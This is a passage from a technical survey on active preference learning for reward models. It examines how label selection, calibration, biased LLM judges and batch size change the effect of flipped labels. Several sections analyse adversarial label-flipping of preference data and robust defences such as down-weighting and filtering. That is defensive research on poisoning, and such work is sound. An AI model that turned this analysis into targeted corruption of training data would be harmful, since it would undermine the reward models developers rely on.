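The theorem also assumes that a developer can have the same pair labelled as often as the design requires. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the theorem to rankings of whole lists of answers. The design there divides the labelling among lists and evens out the information across lists rather than across pairs.

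### Greedy selection and entropy selection

An active learner usually adds pairs round by round rather than computing a whole design in advance. Algorithms that Valerii Fedorov and Henry Wynn published in the early 1970s build D-optimal designs in much the same way, by repeatedly giving more weight to the candidate with the largest v·zᵀM⁻¹z. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) use greedy optimal design to choose batches of comparisons. Their method needed significantly fewer comparisons for similar performance, although part of the reduction may come from updating the model less often.

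A label has its greatest leverage when it arrives, so the selector's preference for high-leverage pairs does not make the final dataset fragile. If v stays the same, every later label either lowers that leverage or leaves it unchanged. In the toy model, a label on humour has a leverage of 0.20 when it is the only one and 0.07 when it is one of ten.

The table compares the results of two selectors that each add 60 labels to the toy dataset. Every new pair differs by one unit of a single feature, and the outcome variances stay at their earlier values. The entropy selector divides its labels evenly between formality and humour, which it scores equally.

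| | Formality | Correctness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 labels, 0.010 each | 4 labels, 0.110 each | none |
| 60 more by information gain | 100 labels, 0.010 each | 31 labels, 0.028 each | 33 labels, 0.027 each |
| 60 more by entropy | 130 labels, 0.007 each | 4 labels, 0.110 each | 30 labels, 0.029 each |

Selection by information gain starts with humour comparisons, then alternates between humour and correctness as their leverages converge. It would add about 195 labels before selecting a formality comparison. The largest leverage in the dataset drops from 0.110 to 0.028.

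Entropy selection, which ignores coverage, leaves it at 0.110. Where this selector repeatedly picks the same kind of pair, the labels it collects have low leverage. The high leverage stays with the labels it did not select, here the four on correctness, so one mistake among those four can matter more than several among the new labels.

The imbalance could be much larger in Zhao and Jun's artificial pool, where the near ties lay close to a single line in a 15-feature space. If 19,000 of 20,000 labels lay exactly on such a line and there were no regularisation, those labels would share a total leverage of at most 1, because they supply information about only one direction. The other 1,000 would share at least 14, so a label off the line would have, on average, more than 260 times the leverage of a label on it.

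There can also be good reasons to leave leverage uneven. Suppose Zhao and Jun's ratio-based design, which is meant only to settle winners, covers two features that never appear in the same comparison, one with a margin of 0.1 and the other with a margin of 1. The near tie then gets about 80 times as many labels, so each of its labels has about one-eightieth of the leverage. With 1,000 labels in total, the clear pair would get about 12. Flipping one of those would lower the pair's estimated win probability from 0.73 to about 0.65, which does not change the winner. A developer who cares only about winners can accept that, even though the few labels on the clear pair are by far the most influential in the dataset.

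### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Theorists who study corrupted feedback have asked how to limit the damage from deliberately flipped labels. Their remedies reduce the weight of comparisons in poorly covered directions, but do not reduce a comparison's weight just because it is a near tie. This supports the idea that influence depends mainly on coverage.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) analyses an algorithm that picks two options in each of T rounds and receives a label indicating which one won. An adversary sees each pair and its true label, and may flip up to C labels in total. The paper measures regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Regret does not measure the accuracy of the final reward model, so the results bear only indirectly on a fixed preference dataset.

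The algorithm fits its weights by logistic regression or a similar model, but multiplies each comparison's contribution by

w = min(1, a/√s)

Here √s is, up to a constant, the standard error of the margin when the comparison arrives, and a is a threshold. Comparisons with a standard error below the threshold keep their full weight. Their version of the information matrix replaces each v with κ, the smallest slope of the curve that converts margins into win probabilities. For the Bradley–Terry model, κ is the smallest possible outcome variance.

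In the toy model, the standard errors are 1 for humour, 0.75 for correctness and 0.2 for formality. With a threshold of 0.25, the weights are 0.25, 0.33 and 1. The humour and formality pairs are both exact ties, but humour gets the lowest weight and formality the highest. For the humour pair, the lower weight cuts the effect of a flip on the margin from 0.80 to about 0.24, and the information gain from 0.112 to 0.030. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to the labels that an information-gain selector would choose first.

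The weight w limits the damage that C flips can do. A sum determines the fit, and each flip changes that sum by w·z. Relative to the information already collected, this change has size w·√s, and w is chosen to keep it at or below a. Later comparisons add information, which can only make it smaller. All C flips together can therefore move the estimate by at most a·C on this scale. Di and colleagues set a proportional to 1/C, so the error bars need not grow with the number of flips.

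The price is slower learning from the discounted comparisons. Di and colleagues bound it with a running version of the leverage sum. In a finished dataset the leverages sum to at most d. If one adds up the leverages at the moment each label arrives, before later labels reduce them, the total is still only about d·log T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

d·√T/κ + d·C/κ

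where the first term is the ordinary cost of learning and the second is the cost of the flips. The cost of the flips grows with their number but not with the number of rounds. At a fixed error rate, however, C grows in proportion to T and soon dominates. The two terms are equal when C = √T, which is 71 flips in 5,000 rounds (1.4 per cent) or 22 flips in 500 (4.5 per cent).

No algorithm can do better in general. Di and colleagues construct a case with d options in which the adversary makes comparisons involving the best option look random until it has used up its budget. The algorithm must then compare options about C times each to tell which is best, which takes on the order of d·C comparisons. The argument uses a response curve with a constant slope of κ near zero, so it does not establish how much κ must matter under the Bradley–Terry model.

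That question matters because κ can be tiny. It is 0.045 if margins reach 3 and about 0.0025 if they reach 6. For the Bradley–Terry curve, Di and colleagues give a second algorithm that removes 1/κ from the term that grows with √T, but not from the term for flips. They explain that an adversary can wait for lopsided comparisons, where the curve is nearly flat. This is consistent with the larger effect of flips on the margins of lopsided pairs.

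The developer also needs to know C, or at least an upper limit on it. Di and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the assumed limit is too high, though with more discounting, but fails if the true number of flips exceeds the limit. Assuming a limit of about √T flips does not change the order of the bound.

Later papers use the same weight in harder settings. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) adds labels that arrive late. Missing labels make the dataset smaller, which gives each label already received more leverage, so Oh argues that delays and corruption make each other worse. With the weights, the regret bound is of order d·(√T + C + D), where D measures the delays, so the effects of corruption and delay on the bound only add.

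In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study a learner that tries to improve its worst outcomes, such as the average of the worst fifth. An error in those outcomes counts up to five times as much as it would in an ordinary average, and the flip term in their bound grows by the same factor. In simulations with 20 flips in 6,000 rounds and known dynamics, the weighted method had a regret of about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, while a method with equal weights and a wider allowance for corruption had about 5,400 to 5,500. The comparison supports weighting as a way to get tighter guarantees, but it is weaker evidence that weighting improves accuracy, because a third method that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either. However, the third method's error bars became unreliable, and with 80 flips they failed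 to cover the true reward in every trial.

For a dataset that already exists, Yang and colleagues propose a simpler defence in their paper on robust DPO. If an attacker may have flipped up to K labels, the developer removes or down-weights the K comparisons with the longest feature differences z. Ranking the comparisons this way requires neither a fitted model nor the labels. But it ignores coverage, so it treats the humour and formality pairs in the toy model alike, even though flipping them has very different effects. Removing the longest differences also discards some of the most informative labels, and Yang and colleagues account for this loss in their bounds separately from the effect of the remaining flips. In their experiments, removal helped most when the flips were concentrated on the pairs with the longest differences.

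## How does the model's calibration change the result?

Entropy and information-gain selectors both use the reward model's predictions, so errors in those predictions change which comparisons people label. An overconfident reward model makes an information-gain selector favor apparent ties more, while an underconfident one makes it favor poorly covered pairs more, whatever their margins. If the stated margin uncertainty s is too small, the selector skips pairs where a single flipped label would greatly change the reward model.

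Calibration matters when a developer chooses pairs and forecasts flip effects for labels that do not exist yet. It does not change a flip's effect on a given fit. The earlier formulas approximate that effect from the outcome variances v at the fitted weights, whether or not the fitted win probabilities match people's choices. There seems to be no study that varies a reward model's calibration and then measures flip effects, so the conclusions about flips here come from the formulas and toy examples.

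### Margins that are all too large or too small

The simplest calibration error occurs when the model multiplies every true margin by the same constant. The pairs with margins closest to zero stay closest to zero, so an entropy selector makes the same choices. An information-gain selector weighs v against s, and rescaling changes v much more for some pairs than for others, so its choices can change. The table shows a pair with a true margin of 2 and s held fixed.

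| Margins are | Apparent margin | Apparent win probability | v as a share of a tie's | s needed to match a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1 | 0.73 | 79% | 1.3 times the tie's |
| Correct | 2 | 0.88 | 42% | 2.4 times |
| Doubled | 4 | 0.98 | 7% | 14 times |

Doubling the margins makes the selector behave more like an entropy selector, because almost no lopsided pair has 14 times the uncertainty of the ties in the pool. Halving them makes it rank pairs almost entirely by s.

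In practice, a second error partly cancels this one, because a developer usually computes s from the same model and H also contains v. Doubling the margins makes the existing labels on lopsided pairs look less informative, which raises s for similar pairs. If all the information about a direction comes from n labels on identical pairs, v·s is 1/n at any scale and the errors cancel completely. Scale errors therefore matter most where a pair's coverage comes from regularisation or from pairs with quite different margins.

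Errors in the scale of the model's margins also matter when the selector decides how different two responses should be. Along a single feature direction, information peaks at a margin of about 2.4. If the model doubled the true margins, the selector would pick pairs with a true margin of 1.2, which carry 58 per cent of the maximum information. If the model halved them, it would pick pairs with a true margin of 4.8, which carry 42 per cent and in which the favoured response wins more than 99 per cent of the time.

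Multiplying every s by a constant has the opposite effect. It changes the forecast effects of a flip but not the ranking, because information gain rises with v·s. Zhao and Jun's subtracting rule, c·√s − |m|, is sensitive to both kinds of error.

Scale errors are easy to correct. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the log-odds by one number fitted to held-out labels. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applied it to language models that moderate content. All the general-purpose models were overconfident, with fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, and the correction cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The correction left the ranking of items by confidence unchanged, as it would for an entropy selector. These results give an idea of how large scale errors can be, though moderators are not reward models. In a reward model that needed a temperature of 2.7, a pair with a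 true margin of 1 would appear to have 24 per cent of a tie's outcome variance instead of its true 79 per cent.

A developer who corrects the scale after training needs both the corrected and the uncorrected probabilities. The corrected ones are better for choosing pairs, but predicting how a flipped label would change the existing fit requires the uncorrected ones, because they determine the curvature of the training loss.

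### Measured calibration

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that estimate their own uncertainty. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.10 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. The smaller models made many predictions near 0.5, while the researchers suspect that the larger ones were more overconfident. If so, an information-gain selector would favour coverage with a small reward model and apparent ties with a large one. The researchers applied a cut-off on calibration error when choosing the training settings, so developers who skip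 this step may get worse calibration.

Training can greatly reduce a model's calibration error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7 per cent on RewardBench for an untuned model with 32 billion parameters. Training it as a reward model lowered the ECE to 10.6 per cent, and an additional training technique lowered it to 5.2 per cent. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of less than 3 per cent on another benchmark, but only after a scale and an offset were fitted to half of the test data. The model's margins therefore track its accuracy once their scale is corrected, but this result gives little evidence about the raw margins that a selector would use.

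Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard on choosing the best of four responses and found that calibration and accuracy were strongly but not perfectly correlated. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where, they suggest, one small error can ruin an answer that otherwise looks good. They leave the effects of poor calibration on later training to future work.

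These averages are a limited guide to selection. An error of 0.10 hardly changes v near a tie, since v is 0.25 at a win probability of 0.5 and 0.24 at 0.6. But if the model predicts 0.98 and the true probability is 0.88, the computed v is less than a fifth of its correct value.

Benchmarks also usually record which response is better, not what share of people would choose it. If 70 per cent of people prefer the response that the benchmark lists as better, a prediction of 0.70 matches their preferences exactly but counts as underconfident on the benchmark. A reward model that looks well calibrated on such a test may therefore be overconfident about the human labels that an active learner collects.

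### Pairs that only look tied

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be wrong about every pair. Suppose it gives the first response in each of two pairs a win probability of 0.5, but people choose that response 95 per cent of the time in one pair and 5 per cent in the other. People choose the first response 50 per cent of the time on average, so the ECE is zero, and an entropy selector treats both pairs as ties.

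Labels on these pairs are useful because they correct the model quickly, but the developer underestimates how much a flipped label changes the margin. With 100 labels on one of these pairs, the developer would expect a flip to move the margin by 0.04, as on an exact tie, but if the labels split 95 to 5, it moves by 0.19. The forecast change in win probability is still about right. Random labelling errors also do more harm than the developer would expect, because they bias the margins of lopsided pairs towards zero.

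Confident mistakes are harder to find. If the model favors long answers by a margin of 3 with a small s, but people are evenly split, both selectors are unlikely to choose those pairs for labeling. Occasionally labeling randomly chosen pairs would reveal the error.

Developers also use predicted probabilities to filter labels they already have. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added errors to preference data and kept only the pairs with a confident Bradley–Terry prediction. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the pairs and still improved the trained language model when the errors were concentrated on pairs with similar rewards. Filtering did not help when the errors were distributed randomly across pairs.

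The confidence scores came from the same reward model that defined the correct answers, so they were more accurate than any developer's would be. If a reward model doubled every margin, a confidence threshold of 0.8 would keep pairs with a true win probability as low as 0.67. Filtering by confidence also works poorly with entropy selection, because it would discard most of the labels the selector had just collected.

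### The cold start

Before there are any labels, regularisation holds every weight at zero. Every pair then has a margin of zero and an entropy of 1 bit, so an entropy selector cannot rank the pairs and chooses arbitrarily. If the order of the two responses is random, these predictions have an ECE of zero, because the first response wins half the time. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that score reasoning steps, warns that a model that always predicts the average looks perfectly calibrated by this measure.

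With no labels, an information-gain selector can still rank the pairs. H is then λ·I and s is the squared length of z divided by λ, so the selector picks the pairs with the largest feature differences. These first choices depend on how the network scales its features, not on what people value.

An early flip can also have lasting effects. Suppose the first label on a humour pair is wrong in the toy model with weak regularisation (λ = 0.01). The fit gives the wrong response a win probability of 0.966, a margin of about 3.3. The pair's entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.21 bits, so an entropy selector now ranks any apparent tie above it, including a formality pair that already has a hundred labels, and may never return to humour. The humour pair still has an information gain of about 0.28, compared with 0.005 for the formality pair, so an information-gain selector would soon select it again, and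 the new label could correct the mistake.

Experiments with very few labels also favour information gain. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained small reward networks on simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, with a budget of 60 labels. They compared five ways of representing uncertainty about the weights. Information gain was the only selection rule that matched or beat random choice with all five. Entropy and a rule that picks the pairs on which sampled models disagree most each did worse than random with at least one.

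The paper's own method keeps a normal distribution over the network's weights and updates it after each label, but only along 200 directions. It normally finds those directions by training the network on a small initial dataset. Random directions also worked, so the method can start without any labels.

### Uncertainty estimates that are too small

Developers of large reward models mostly estimate s in one of two ways. The first is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same data and measure the spread of their margins for a pair. The second is a last-layer Bayesian method, which computes zᵀH⁻¹z from the network's frozen features, as in the earlier sections.

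The members of an ensemble can agree even where they have no data. A linear reward with an ordinary penalty has only one best set of weights, so fully trained members that share the same data all reach the same weights. Their spread is then zero even for a pair that tests humour, on which there are no data. One remedy, used in *RewardUQ*, is to penalise each member for moving away from its own random starting point. Labels still pull the members together in well-tested directions, but each member stays near its starting point in untested directions, so the members continue to disagree there.

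Small ensembles also give noisy estimates. Zhou and Biyik used five members, which is a common choice. If margins are normally distributed across members, an ensemble of five will understate s by a factor of four or more about 9 per cent of the time by chance.

Last-layer methods depend on the frozen features. If the network gives a correct proof and a subtly wrong one nearly the same features, their feature difference z is close to zero, and so are the margin and s. An entropy selector would treat the pair as a tie, and an information-gain selector would ignore it because the two proofs are nearly identical in feature space. Ignoring the pair is reasonable only while the features stay frozen, because s does not measure how the label could affect the model when the developer retrains the whole network.

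Some shortcuts make s too small in a less obvious way. To save computation, the Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* leaves v out of the information matrix and counts every label as one unit. Consider again 100 judgements of a single pair, with no regularisation:

| Votes | s with v included | s with v left out |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 99–1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

Dividing every s by four would not change the ranking by information gain. Here, however, the shortcut divides one s by four and the other by about a hundred, which obscures which pair's margin is far more sensitive to a flip.

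An understated s has the same effect whatever its cause. Suppose the true s for a tie is 1 but the model estimates 0.05. The developer would expect a flipped label to change the win probability by about 0.01, but the actual change would be 0.20. The apparent information gain would fall from 0.112 to 0.006, so the selector would treat the pair much like the well-tested formality pair.

The available tests of uncertainty estimates are reassuring but limited. *RewardUQ* turns each model's uncertainty into upper and lower bounds on the win probability, and measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside them. This error was typically below 0.04, though it was much higher for one ensemble built on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. The measure does not penalise bounds that are too wide. Averaging over bins can also hide a few pairs whose uncertainty is badly understated,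 which are the pairs where a flipped label matters most.

Zhou and Biyik's method had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five they compared. An actively trained ensemble beat it on the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. They ran this comparison on one task with three random seeds, which is too little to show whether better calibration leads to better selection.

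### Adding coverage of the prompts

Another way to guard against a poor s is to add a measure of coverage that does not depend on the reward model. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) did this with BAL-PM in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They trained an ensemble of small networks on a language model's frozen features and scored each pair by BALD, the information-gain rule described earlier. They added a term to this score that favours prompts in sparse regions of the feature space with few labelled prompts nearby.

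On human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, BAL-PM needed about 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to predict equally well, as measured by log-likelihood. On summaries of news articles, used only for testing, it needed 68 per cent fewer. BALD alone did no better than random selection on the Reddit data. Only about 70 per cent of the prompts in its batches were distinct, and its first batch included some prompts more than ten times. Some of this repetition comes from choosing 320 pairs at once, but Melo and colleagues also blame biased uncertainty estimates.

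The added term had the most influence early on, when the ensemble had seen few labels, and its influence declined as coverage improved. This is useful in a cold start because the term does not use labels, so a flipped label cannot distort it. Removing either part of the score made the results worse, so the ensemble was still needed. Replacing the ensemble's disagreement with the overall unpredictability of the label also made the results worse, which Melo and colleagues attribute to the high level of noise in preference data.

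However, BAL-PM measures the coverage of prompts, while s depends on the difference between two responses. A prompt on a new subject can still produce two answers that differ only in formality, and a label on that pair would add very little. BAL-PM would also give high scores to nonsensical prompts if they were scattered across the feature space.

### Biased judges

In many datasets a language model, usually called an LLM judge, chooses between the responses instead of a person. Judges are not obviously less accurate than people. In results that Gao and colleagues collected, 19 to 37 per cent of human labels on one benchmark disagreed with the reference answers, compared with 15 to 34 per cent of AI labels. But a judge may make the same mistake every time, such as favouring a certain style, and these errors do not average out the way random flips on ties do.

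Active selection can expose a bias that ordinary calibration tests miss, as Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. Let δ be the judge's probability of choosing the first response minus the corresponding probability for people. At the correct weights, human labels pull the fit equally in both directions on average. A judge's label adds an average pull of

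δ·z

These pulls may cancel over a typical set of comparisons but not over the pairs that a selector picks.

Suppose a judge gives the long answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred in every comparison, while people choose it 40 per cent of the time for factual questions and 60 per cent for creative ones. With equal numbers of both, the judge is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose the selector picks 400 factual and 100 creative comparisons. People would choose the long answer 220 times and the judge would choose it about 250 times, which is equivalent to flipping about 30 labels from short to long. If the reward model has a single weight for length, that weight would be about 0.24 higher in log-odds than if the model were fitted to human labels on the same pairs. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not reduce the error.

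Du and colleagues therefore estimate the human reward and the judge's deviations together, using some human labels, and discount information that could reflect either. If A is the apparent information about the reward, D the information about the judge's deviations and C the overlap between them, the information that remains is

A − C·D⁻¹·Cᵀ

If the judge may be biased about length, and every selected pair that differs in correctness also differs proportionally in length, the judge's labels alone cannot separate the effect of correctness from the effect of length. The selector maximises precision only where errors in the reward would change the language model's behaviour.

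The test used archived Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges, 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret in the table is the loss from optimising for the fitted reward instead of a reference reward based on separate human data.

| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
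| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Entropy selection left the reward model worse than it was before the new labels, but judge bias may not be the reason. A model updated with only the new human labels, which carry no judge bias, had an even higher regret of 18.25. This suggests that too little information can do as much damage as bias. The differences in accuracy are also tiny, and the reward had only two features.

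Adjusting for bias requires a good estimate of the bias. In simulations with 960 new judge labels, the adjusted design did worse than a similar unadjusted design when there were few earlier comparisons from which to learn the judge's deviations. The two designs did about equally well with 960 earlier comparisons, and the adjusted design did better with 1,920.

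## How does batch size change the influence of one label?

If a selector scores each pair separately, a larger batch usually weakens the effect of one flipped label, because the batch fills with near-identical pairs whose correct labels outweigh the wrong one. Scoring the batch as a whole avoids these near-duplicates, so each label keeps its full effect. Once the dataset is fixed, batch size makes no difference to a linear reward model. It matters only because it changes which pairs the selector chooses and how soon a wrong label can affect those choices.

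### Near-copies in one batch

The simplest selectors fill a batch by scoring the whole pool with one fitted reward model and taking the highest-scoring pairs. Taking one pair does not change the other scores, because its label is not yet known. If one pair scores highly, so do all similar pairs. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) point out in *BatchBALD* that BALD, the information-gain rule described earlier, would therefore pick every copy of an informative example.

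Pools of language-model responses contain a lot of this redundancy. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs, but the feature differences of those pairs span at most nine dimensions, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

Suppose a batch contains k copies of an exact tie with margin uncertainty s = 1. Each label adds 0.25 to the information about the margin, so after the refit one flip moves the margin by about

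1/(1 + k/4)

The table also gives the effect of reversing every label when they all favoured the same response. The exact column comes from refitting, with a normal distribution of variance 1 in place of all the other data.

| Copies | One flip, margin | One flip, win probability | All flipped, formula | All flipped, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
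| 10 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Nine honest labels on copies of the same pair cut the effect of a single flip by almost two-thirds. Ten flips in the same direction do much more damage than one flip on a pair that appears only once. But if the pair is an exact tie, ten such flips are rarely possible, because all ten honest labels would agree in less than one batch in 500. If the labels split 5–5, reversing all ten changes nothing, so an attacker would reverse only the five on one side, which moves the margin by about 1.6.

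The copies protect the estimate only if their errors are independent. *Noisy Batch Active Learning with Deterministic Annealing* (2019) points out that repeated annotation cannot remove errors caused by systematic bias.

### Scores for whole batches

The D-optimal gain extends easily from one pair to a batch. Add the information from all the pairs in the batch to H, and take half the increase in the logarithm of the determinant:

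½·log det(H + sum of v·z·zᵀ) − ½·log det(H)

This comes to ½·log(3.5), or 0.63, for ten copies of the tie, and 1.12 for ten ties in unrelated directions, each with s = 1. Adding up the individual scores gives 1.12 in both cases, so a selector that scores pairs separately cannot distinguish the two batches.

Finding the best batch exactly would mean checking every combination of pairs, so a selector usually picks one pair at a time and adds its information to H before scoring the rest. The selector can do this without the label, because Fisher information does not depend on it. The first copy of the tie has a gain of 0.112, the second 0.091 and the tenth 0.037, while an unrelated pair stays at 0.112. The joint rule therefore picks unrelated pairs as long as the pool contains them. Liu and colleagues warn that such rules rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers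 have not fully studied how good it is for deep networks.

BatchBALD does the same for BALD by using the joint entropy of all the labels in the batch instead of each label's own entropy. Summing the individual BALD scores counts shared information more than once, so the sum is never smaller than the joint score. Kirsch and colleagues prove that choosing the batch greedily achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible joint score.

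The joint entropy takes a lot of computation because ten comparisons have 1,024 possible patterns of labels, and forty have about a trillion. Kirsch and colleagues compute the entropy exactly for roughly the first four items in a batch and then estimate it from random samples. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation that takes less computation for large batches. The determinant avoids the problem because it requires only one matrix, whatever the batch size.

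Kirsch and colleagues showed the benefit in image classification, using a standard set of handwritten digits. When they included each image three times with slight noise and selected ten images at a time, BALD did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD handled the duplicates. On the original dataset, raising the batch size from 1 to 40 reduced BALD's accuracy substantially and BatchBALD's only slightly. BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 250 for BALD.

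A diverse batch gives less protection against wrong labels. In the batch of ten unrelated ties, each label keeps its full effect of 0.80 on the margin and 0.20 on the win probability. The leverages of the ten labels sum to 2.0, compared with 0.71 for the ten copies. However, the diverse batch reduces uncertainty more. Averaged over the ten directions, it lowers the margin uncertainty from 1 to 0.80, while the ten copies, which inform only one direction, lower it to 0.93. Joint scoring therefore saves labels by removing redundancy, but that redundancy would have diluted the effect of a flipped label.

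Other selectors favor diverse batches without computing the joint information. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) scores each possible batch using the determinant of a similarity matrix. For two equally informative comparisons with similarity c, the determinant is proportional to 1 − c², so a pair with similarity 0.9 has 0.19 times the determinant of an unrelated pair.

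The experiment used simulated robots with a linear Bradley–Terry reward, batches of ten comparisons, and 100 random reward functions for each task. The determinant rule learned the reward best in four of the five tasks. Simply taking the ten most informative comparisons was the worst method in four tasks and tied for worst in the fifth. The simulated users never made mistakes, so the experiment did not measure the effect of flipped labels.

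Their similarity measure also wrongly treats z and −z as very different, because it depends on the distance between feature differences. The two vectors represent the same pair of responses in opposite orders. The log-determinant treats them identically, because z·zᵀ is the same for both.

BAL-PM, the method from Melo and colleagues that adds prompt coverage to BALD, updates only part of its score within a batch. After each pick, it lowers the scores of nearby prompts but keeps the ensemble's uncertainty fixed until the next refit. For most of training, its batches contained no repeated prompts.

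### Batch size and the total number of labels

A regularised linear reward model has exactly one best fit to any dataset. If the developer refits it from scratch, the same 1,000 labelled comparisons give the same weights whether they arrived in eight batches or all at once. Reversing one of those labels, with the pairs held fixed, also changes the weights in the same way in both cases. Each label has more influence on average in a run of 500 labels in small batches than in a run of 5,000 in large ones, but only because the smaller run has fewer labels.

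The table keeps the total number of labels fixed to isolate the effect of batch size. It uses the earlier example of adding 60 labels to the toy dataset, this time with information gain throughout. The selector never picks formality.

| How the selector picks 60 pairs | Humour | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of 60, scored separately | 60 labels, leverage 0.016 each | 4 labels, 0.110 each |
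| Six batches of 10, scored separately | 30 labels, 0.029 each | 34 labels, 0.026 each |
| One batch of 60, scored jointly | 33 labels, 0.027 each | 31 labels, 0.028 each |

With a single batch and separate scores, every pick is a humour pair, because humour starts with the highest score and nothing lowers it. Flipping one of those 60 labels has very little effect. The four old correctness labels keep their high leverage, so flipping one of them changes its own pair's win probability about seven times as much as flipping a humour label does. Refitting after every ten labels fixes most of this, since the selector switches to correctness once the first ten humour labels are included in the fit.

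The last row is identical to the result of picking pairs one at a time. When the outcome variances are fixed, the information matrix does not depend on the labels, so waiting for them would not change any choice. In a real linear model, refitting updates the estimated margins and hence v, and a joint D-optimal selector loses only these updates by using a large batch.

A neural reward model's features change with every refit, and two training runs on the same data can end at different weights. Kirsch et al. and Melo et al. restart the model from fresh weights after each batch, which reduces its dependence on earlier rounds. Continuing from the previous weights instead may give early labels extra influence, since the model trains on them in every round.

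### How an early flip changes later choices

The flip effects described so far assume that the set of pairs is fixed. During active learning, a wrong label can also change which comparisons people see next. With 1,000 labels in total, a flip in the first batch can affect the choice of 999 later pairs if the batch size is 1, 875 if the batch size is 125, and none if the developer buys all 1,000 labels at once.

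In the toy model with λ = 1, if the first humour label favours the funnier response, the fitted margin for one unit of humour becomes 0.40. Reversing the label makes it −0.40. Both margins give the same outcome variance and the same s, so neither selector's scores change for pairs that differ only in humour. The scores do change for pairs that mix features. If one response is one unit funnier and one unit more correct than the other, its margin is 1.40 with the original label and 0.60 with the flipped one. The flip raises the pair's entropy from 0.72 to 0.94 bits and its information gain from 0.098 to 0.136, so both selectors become more likely to select it.

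Whether this makes things worse depends on which examples the learner picks next. *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps* (2020), which trains classifiers on simulation data, reports that a mislabelled example often leads the learner to pick others near it, whose labels help to correct the error if it was random. In the mixed pair above, a new label would likewise give some evidence about humour. But *Noisy Batch Active Learning with Deterministic Annealing* warns that a poor early model can also lead to the wrong selections, as happened with the entropy selector after one wrong humour label in the earlier cold-start example.

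A larger first batch would have helped there. Suppose it had contained five humour pairs on which people agree, with one label wrong. Fitting to that 4–1 split would have given the right response a win probability of about 0.80 instead of 0.034. The near-copies that waste labels later are useful here, because the selector does not act on any label until it has several.

Kirsch and colleagues treat a batch size of one as the ideal because each choice can then use every earlier label. Their argument concerns how much information the labels provide under the model, and it does not account for label errors that are unexpected under that model.

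### Experiments with different batch sizes

Shen and colleagues ran the most relevant test for language models, repeating their comparison of selection rules with batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. Both D-optimal rules produced better reward models with smaller batches, and their results were generally more stable. The other rules, including entropy and BatchBALD, showed no clear trend.

More frequent refitting may not be the whole reason, because small batches also gave the D-optimal rules more pairs to choose from. The selector got a new pool of 20,000 pairs in every round. By the time a run with batches of 125 had collected 1,000 labels, it had drawn on eight pools and taken the top 0.6 per cent of each, whereas a run with a batch of 1,000 had drawn on one pool and taken the top 5 per cent.

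The D-optimal score applies to a whole batch, but an approximation avoids the search over combinations by scoring each pair separately, according to how much the determinant would change if a little of that pair were removed from the full pool. A direction that is common in the pool gets a lower score, which helps reduce redundancy, but exact copies all score the same, so the selector can take all of them together. Smaller batches would limit this redundancy, which could also explain part of the trend.

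Shen and colleagues recommend small batches with frequent retraining, because their reward model takes only a few minutes to retrain on 10,000 labels. This is hard for a developer whose labels arrive once a week. *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning* (2022) offers some reassurance. It proves that a learner that balances informativeness and diversity can keep the optimal learning rate even as its batches grow with the pool. The amount of label noise governs the trade-off.

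None of these experiments measures the effect of a single flip. *Batch Decorrelation for Active Metric Learning* (2020), which learns a measure of similarity from comparisons among three items, comes closest. As batches grew, uncertainty sampling got worse and sometimes fell below random selection, while a method that removed correlated comparisons increased its lead. A separate test reversed some comparisons at random. Every method got worse, but the decorrelated one still beat random selection at moderate levels of added noise. This is mild evidence that diverse batches remain worthwhile when some labels are wrong, even though each label in them has more influence. The test involved many random errors at once and does not show whether one error matters more in small batches or large ones.

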